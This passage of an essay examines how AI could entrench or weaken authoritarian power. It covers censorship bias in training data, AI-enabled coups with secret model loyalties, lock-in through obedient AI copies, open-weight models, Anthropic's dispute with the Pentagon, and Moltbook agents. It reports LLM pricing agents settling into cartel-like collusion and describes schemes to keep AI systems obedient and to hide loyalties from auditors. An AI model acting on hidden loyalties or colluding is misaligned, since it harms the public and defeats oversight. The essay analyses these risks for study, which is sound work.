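None of these tests shows that a refusal stopped anyone from organizing. A person who wants to start a petition can still write it and knock on doors without an assistant. Refusals would matter far more if most people relied on assistants for everyday contact with strangers. The earlier experiment with students in Beijing suggests that many people would not look for an alternative.

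### State media and persuasion

Chinese censorship can also affect models that Chinese companies didn't build. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models, as part of a case study of China's media. As Liu and colleagues summarize the main result, exposure to state-controlled media can make a model give a more favourable portrayal of the institutions and leaders those media promote. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, using a classifier that was 91% accurate at telling sanitized text from other text. A government that publishes a great deal and deletes what its critics write will influence any model that learns from the remaining text, even if it never targets American companies.

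Text missing from a model's training data may harm new networks more than the propaganda in it. Pan and Xu note that accounts of protests are largely absent from the Chinese text available for training. Polish strikers in 1980 stayed inside their shipyards because they remembered what had happened in the streets in 1970. A model trained without accounts of an earlier strike can't pass on that strike's lessons.

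An assistant could also try to change what people want. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had British participants discuss political issues with chatbots. The conversations shifted participants' stated views, and training a model to persuade made it more effective but less accurate. This is good evidence that chatbots can persuade, but changes in British survey answers don't show that they can make people loyal to a regime. A ruler may not need loyalty anyway, since on Kuran's account it is enough that each discontented person believes the others are content.

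### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a perfectly isolated population has some leverage as long as its rulers depend on its people. Solidarity could stop work in the shipyards, Andover could collect the king's war tax, and the police in Leipzig could let the marchers pass.

Mann described how rulers escape such dependence. Groups outside the state first give it resources because central organization does something useful for them, such as running a common store of grain or commanding an army. Later they find they can't control the organization they set up. Historically, though, rulers kept losing these gains to their own agents. AI has no heirs to leave land to, so a ruler who replaced officials with it might keep what earlier rulers lost.

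Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A plotter used to need soldiers who would follow illegal orders and officials who would keep the ministries running afterwards, and any of them could refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove that check. They worry most about three possibilities. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Developers could build in a secret loyalty that auditors fail to find. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy or hacking. Their remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

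*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, firms and states that keep using people fall behind those that replace them. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to worry about voters' wages or schooling. Those companies can also spend their wealth on influencing the law, which weakens another way for the public to correct the trend.

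A general strike illustrates the loss of leverage. If people produce 90% of a country's output and a third of them stop work, output falls by about 30%. If they produce only 5%, the same strike reduces output by less than 2%.

This calculation assumes that each worker contributes separately, which is often false. A port with automated cranes can still shut down if the only three technicians who can repair them walk out. Until AI can do every essential job, the people who do the remaining ones may gain leverage, even if everyone else loses it. But they would be few enough for a ruler to pay well or watch closely.

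States funded by oil offer a partial test, since they need few taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made them more authoritarian. Oil revenue also did not keep the shah of Iran in power. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and the shah left the following January. But an oil state still needs oil workers and soldiers, so we can't tell from its history what would happen to a state that needed neither.

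In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that AI will replace people rapidly. They expect organizations to take decades to adopt AI fully, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. If they are right, the people supervising AI would be a new group that could withhold its work. Sania and colleagues similarly find that AI-enabled control depends on choices by developers, administrators and users. But that finding describes present systems, and a ruler who feared the supervisors would have a strong reason to automate their work too.

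People might also keep power without doing useful work. Pensioners in democracies produce little for the market, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. This is a fair reply to Kulveit and colleagues for countries where courts and elections still function, because citizens could vote to tax AI companies while they have the power. The reply is weaker for a fused regime, where pensioners' votes don't count.

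### Caplan on why totalitarian regimes ended

Even a ruler who needed no help from other people would grow old. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), treats succession as the main reason totalitarian regimes have not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, but Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while they were starving millions of people. These regimes changed when successors were unwilling to keep doing what was needed to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng loosened control of the economy, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not control.

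Caplan thinks these successors lost faith largely because richer and freer countries existed and senior officials saw them firsthand. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and might fall too far behind to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and it could stagnate without being threatened by foreign rivals.

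Caplan expects better surveillance to add little to a regime's control, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. Technologies that could identify them, breed more obedient citizens or keep a leader alive indefinitely would therefore help a regime more than cameras in every home. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, but admitted that this involved guesswork.

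Poland is hard to fit into this account because much of the pressure for reform came from striking workers. China also fits only partly, since the farmers of Xiaogang had divided their land before Deng's government allowed it. In both countries, leaders' loss of conviction made room for new networks, which then made it harder to return to the old system.

Removing death might also help rulers less than Caplan supposes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most evidently lose power for other reasons first. But Caplan's argument concerns a few unusually secure tyrants, for whom the gain could be much larger.

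### How low the risk has to be

Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of falling each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 300 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If the risk of collapse is 1% a year, half of all such regimes fall within 69 years, slightly less than the 74 years of Soviet rule. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime has to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.01%. This includes the risk from everything that could bring the regime down, so ending revolts is not enough if coups, wars and quarrels over the succession still add up to 0.5% a year.

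The 1% regime's prospects improve greatly if its risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first 50 years, then halves every 50 years. The yearly risks then add up to about 1 over an unlimited future, which gives the regime about a 37% chance of surviving indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar point: an institution could start with enough stability for a few decades and use that time to become more stable. Past rulers such as the shoguns made their greatest efforts early and then relaxed, but a regime with improving technology might do the opposite.

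No historical record can confirm a yearly risk of 0.01%. A hundred regimes that each lasted a century without falling would give 10,000 years of observation, and at that risk we would expect only one fall in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a lasting totalitarian state would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change. No past state came close. This suggests the task is difficult, but it is weak evidence about a state with tools that no past ruler had.

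### Software that keeps its orders

*AGI and Lock-in* explains how AI might bring the risk so low. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

Later generations have to guess how a founder's written instructions apply to a new situation. An AI system trained in great detail on the founder's wishes could answer new questions, and its owners could store copies in many places. Storage errors would hardly matter. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five.

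The next step is to keep the AI systems obedient. An institution could test them in thousands of simulated crises, reset them often to a trusted state, and have other systems supervise their work. For difficult decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original and ask them to judge. Once it had more loyal AI systems than there were people, it could do without its human supporters and watch anyone able to build a serious weapon or a rival institution. The essay concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it.

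Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that this is feasible and don't estimate how likely anyone is to do it. They are confident about storing values and holding off rivals, but less certain that AI can be made to follow its owners' aims and keep following them. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky lists the idea among the weakest points of his argument about AI's long-term importance and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

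Copying an AI system protects against accidents better than against design flaws. A fire in one data centre leaves the other copies intact, but an argument or computer attack that corrupts one copy may corrupt them all. Similarly, two monitoring models with the same training may flag the same innocent people. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges part of this problem and names cybersecurity as a main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. If a ruler has dismissed every human guard and given the weapons to software that does not obey, the regime would probably end, though the public might not regain any power.

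### Would AI systems divide the work again?

Mann expected new networks to emerge partly because the division of labour leaves each group some control of its own tools. If AI systems did all the work, one system would presumably run the power stations while others commanded drones or heard legal cases. It is unclear whether this division would again create independent centres of power.

There is a good argument that it would not. A general becomes dangerous because soldiers are loyal to their commander, replacements take decades to train, and nobody else can read the general's thoughts. A ruler could replace an AI commander with a fresh copy in minutes and test the copy before trusting it. Thousands of specialized systems could come from one model with one set of aims, and none of them would have a family to enrich or a profession to defend. On this view, specialization produced rivals only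 because specialists had interests of their own and the ruler could neither inspect nor quickly replace them.

The opposing argument is that a ruler might come to depend on AI specialists for what they know, much as an emperor depended on governors, without either side planning it. A system that has run a power grid for ten years has learned things its supervisors haven't. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that constantly resetting a system is incompatible with its acting competently in the world, and that supervisors with less context may be unable to judge every action. It also warns that if each part of an institution kept its own version of the goals, the parts might drift into conflict. The people who assign the work could also recreate old rivalries among the systems, since an army and a secret police that distrust each other will probably insist on separate ones.

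Each argument seems right under different conditions. An institution whose priority was avoiding drift could reset its systems often, ban risky research and, in the extreme case described in *AGI and Lock-in*, halt technological progress. Little would then disturb the original arrangement. An institution that had to keep improving would need systems that keep learning while in use, and its control over them would be less certain.

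The kind of institution a ruler can safely keep depends on whether there are rival countries, as in Caplan's account of closed countries. A government that froze its AI systems while its neighbours improved theirs would eventually be too weak to resist them. Caplan estimates the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number does not fall.

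## New networks and new gaps in the age of AI

A ruler with obedient AI may face rivals at home as well as abroad, because companies, hobbyists and protesters have the technology too. Since 2025 people have organized on chat platforms that their governments don't run and downloaded AI models that nobody can withdraw. AI companies have quarrelled with the states that buy from them, and there is now a social network for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each of these could be a new gap of the kind Mann described.

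### A prime minister chosen on Discord

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media services that had failed to register with it, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption, and on 8 September they marched in Kathmandu. According to Rana's *A generational change in Nepali politics* (2026), security forces fired on unarmed protesters and killed 19. The next day crowds burned state buildings and party offices, and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Some protesters told DW that older "infiltrators" had done the damage. IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports 77 deaths over the two days.

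The government had lifted its ban by then, and the argument over who should govern next moved to Discord, an American chat service popular with gamers. Hami Nepal, a youth group that began as a disaster-relief charity after the 2015 earthquake, hosted the discussion. Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’* describes a debate among more than 10,000 people, many of them Nepalis living abroad. Many others could not log in, so the organizers streamed it on YouTube to about 6,000 more. Participants questioned the protest leaders, tried to contact possible candidates during the debate, and after several hours chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. Sankaran (2025), in *Sushila Karki*, reports that the movement's representatives held several polls that week and that Karki emerged as the favourite.

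The president appointed Karki interim prime minister on 12 September. Members of Hami Nepal told StratNews Global that they had persuaded the president and the army chief to appoint her and were now helping to choose the cabinet. This is the organizers' own account, and the army may have had its own reasons to want a respected judge. Even with the YouTube audience, the debate reached only about one Nepali in 1,900, so it could hardly count as an election. But it gave a leaderless crowd a name to put forward while the army was looking for someone the crowd would accept.

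Nepal then held an ordinary election on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats. Its candidate for prime minister was Balendra Shah, a rapper and structural engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu. Shah took office on 27 March, and the next morning the new government arrested Oli and the former home minister.

In July, the Indian news site Moneycontrol Hindi reported that young people were protesting again, this time against Shah's new government. *Inside the strange, disciplined, unreachable world of Nepal’s Prime Minister* (Pokharel and Pant, 2026) portrays Shah as a leader with 4.7 million Facebook followers and little interest in explaining himself. By August, he also faced scrutiny in parliament, according to India Blooms' *From Gen Z icon to political crossfire* (2026). IANS found that the economy had changed little a year after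 the uprising.

The gap was a meeting place that the state did not own and had just failed to close. The network grew because joining was free and because Hami Nepal already had an organization and, by Al Jazeera's count, more than 160,000 members. Its leverage came from the street protests. After Oli left, the president and the army needed a civilian government that protesters would not attack, and for a few days the people on Discord could help form one. That leverage shrank as soon as Karki took office and called an election, which rewarded a party with candidates and local branches. As in Egypt and East Germany, the people who started the uprising did not go on to govern, although the winners in Nepal were newcomers.

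Nepal was also far from a fused regime. It had competing parties, a fairly free press and an army that negotiated, so we can learn little from it about what people could achieve using Discord against the Chinese Communist Party.

GenZ 212, a Moroccan movement named after the country's dialling code, also used Discord weeks later but achieved much less. It gathered well over 100,000 members there and began protests on 27 September 2025 over poor hospitals and schools. Gendarmes killed three people near Agadir on 1 October, and prosecutors later charged more than 2,000 people. The protesters asked the king to dismiss the government. He did not, but ministers promised more money for health and education, and the protests faded within about a month.

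The two movements had similar tools, members and complaints, so Discord can't be the reason only one government fell. Morocco's security forces held together, and the king stood above the ministers whom the protesters blamed. He could offer concessions without risking his own position, whereas Oli was himself the target. The Moroccan organizers also kept their names secret, unlike KOR's founders in Poland, who had published their names and addresses. Secrecy protected the Moroccans but made them harder to negotiate with.

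### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. As with the alphabet, their makers can't take them back once others have them, whereas Discord's owners can close a server whenever they like.

The best of these models are close to the best that companies sell. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

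Raschka's figures show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. On a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so a company may be further ahead of the public than either comparison suggests.

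Such a model could be very useful to a small group that can't afford lawyers or programmers. Villagers fighting an eviction could have it search thousands of pages of land records, translate their complaint and write the software for a membership list. No company could see their questions or close their account. They could also modify the model to remove the refusals that Chinese companies build into their chatbots.

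### What a download does not include

Few tenants' associations own enough hardware to run the largest AI models. According to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Tenants' associations can instead run a smaller, weaker model on one card, or rent time in a data centre, where the owner can cut them off and the police can ask for records.

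Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. By publishing the weights, it could let other organizations run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gave the model away because doing so could help it compete with American companies, so this was hardly a leak like a scribe teaching the neighbour's children. The company might stop if giving models away no longer helped it compete. The people of Canaan could use the same alphabet for centuries, but a group that relies on downloaded models will fall behind unless a rich company keeps publishing new ones.

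A shortage of computing power matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose a network of 500 people wants to translate 1,000 pages a day, at about 700 tokens a page. That is 700,000 tokens a day, or about eight a second, which a small model on a single good graphics card can manage. Reading every message that a billion people send would take over four million times as much. A state has far more computing power than any opposition group, but its task is also far larger.

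A lack of data is harder for a small group to make up for. A police force can give its model phone locations, bank transfers and private messages, while the villagers can give theirs only what they know or what is public. The same downloaded model is therefore more useful to the police, and governments can run it on their own computers just as easily, as Mali's surveillance platform shows.

A model also does not provide physical force. The villagers may learn from it that their eviction is illegal, but it cannot stop the bulldozer.

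Governments could try to limit the spread of open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, although developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Chips and large data centres seem the most likely places to apply them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent rulings have left the US federal government little room to regulate such models. A fused regime would have no court to restrain it, and it could make possession of an unapproved model a crime. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a file on a private computer, though a regime willing to search phones in the street might try.

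Open-weight models make it easier to run a network that has formed for some other reason. They are not a power network themselves, since people who download the same file don't need to have anything to do with each other. They also give a network no leverage over the regime, which can use the same models and doesn't need anything the network gains from them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The companies that make the leading models have far more to withhold. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous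 warfare.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and cut the company off from the department and everyone affiliated with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

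At one meeting, Hegseth threatened both suppression and something close to absorption, to use the terms applied to earlier regimes. Anthropic still refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that the department kept seeking a contract right after the ban and was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But the designation rested on two laws, and an appeals court in Washington heard the case under the second. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds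 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had already called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured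 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government reasonably argues that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights. Anthropic said it accepted this and offered to help the department move to another vendor. The California court objected because the punishment went much further than ending a contract.

The disputed limit was a weak protection against surveillance because it existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used Claude. If the department wanted to monitor Americans with AI, it could use another company's model. A government that can choose among several AI companies has the same advantage as the kings of France and Spain, who bargained separately with the leading families of each town.

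### Licences in Washington and Beijing

In June 2026 the United States government also began to intervene in public releases of AI models. An executive order that month set up what it described as a voluntary framework for checking the most advanced models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Anthropic's two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as a test of how Washington regulates AI.

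OpenAI yielded without a public fight. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice and points out that the government has not published the system's rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

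Several years earlier, China's government had claimed a say over which technologies leave the country. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added AI techniques, including personalized recommendation, to its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance could then hardly sell TikTok's recommendation software without official approval. If officials applied the same requirement to model weights, they could block a future model like Kimi before anyone downloaded it.

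### Are AI companies rivals of the state?

AI companies are power organizations by any reasonable reading of Mann. They have staff, money, long-term aims and products that governments want. They hold economic power and some ideological power, since people ask their assistants what to believe. They grew in a gap left by governments, which had not built such models themselves and had made few rules for those who did. Customers and investors funded their growth.

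They have real but limited leverage. The department kept negotiating with a company it had just called a security risk, so it evidently wanted Claude. But Anthropic has no soldiers, and it depends on the state for permits, courts and permission to export. It told the appeals court that the blacklisting had put contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at risk.

Help from organizations with their own standing protected Anthropic most. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting on their own behalf. An AI company in China has no comparable allies. The Party had already shown with Ant Group and Didi that it could discipline a large technology company without open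 resistance.

Judging by the evidence from 2026, AI companies look more likely to be absorbed by the state than to rival it, even in the United States. A company that must show its models to officials before release and also sells to those officials becomes a little more like an arm of the state with each new model. Anthropic's refusal is the main evidence against this, and the courts have not yet settled what consequences the company will face.

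Independent AI companies might not keep gaps open for anyone else. The guilds of Ghent and Bruges grew up outside their count's control, then used their power against village weavers. A company whose assistant handles most people's messages, purchases and questions could keep those people apart as effectively as a government could. It might do so simply because strangers who deal with each other directly don't need its product.

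### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents write posts, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts, while humans are "welcome to observe". *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many of them also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. It records more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Even if every post came from a different agent, about 1.3 million had never posted.

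The active agents behave in some ways like people online. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities, and enforced them on others. But in an earlier study reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

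Similar patterns can have different causes. The agents' models learned from human conversation, including arguments about what belongs in a forum, so an agent that scolds another for breaking a rule may be reproducing what people usually write next. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the posting is social at all or an "as-if performance".

It is also uncertain how much of the conversation on Moltbook came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz that called Moltbook a network "any human can control". Wiz found a database that exposed the keys agents used to log in. It also counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. An owner could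 tell an agent what to post, or post in its name.

### When agents coordinate

Experiments show coordination more clearly because researchers know what they told the agents. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed the news along until 13 knew, and five turned up at the right time and place. The researchers hadn't scripted the invitations, but the party was their idea.

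A pricing experiment came closer to an outcome nobody had asked for. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents were told only to seek long-run profit, and they settled on prices above the competitive level. This resembles the unintended results that Mann stresses, since each seller wanted profit and together their agents produced something like a cartel. The gains would still go to the sellers, though, not to the agents.

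Moltbook has a gap of sorts, because no owner can read everything that 88 agents write. But its growth depended on people registering agents and paying for the computing. The agents had little leverage, since none of the studies describes them withholding work from their owners or acting together outside the site. Their goals came mostly from prompts, their resources belonged to people, and any agent's owner could switch it off. On this evidence, Moltbook was a place where many people's tools interacted, with some results they had not planned, rather than a power network in Mann's sense.

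The judgement could change if agents controlled money, paid for their own computing and carried on a shared project after the people who started it lost interest. If they also ran payrolls or power stations, they would have leverage. The norms on Moltbook are a small warning to a ruler who hopes to use AI to lock in a regime, because systems that behave as intended when tested alone may behave differently when they interact with each other.

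Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site in March 2026, about six weeks after it opened. Large companies have bought many other promising newcomers.
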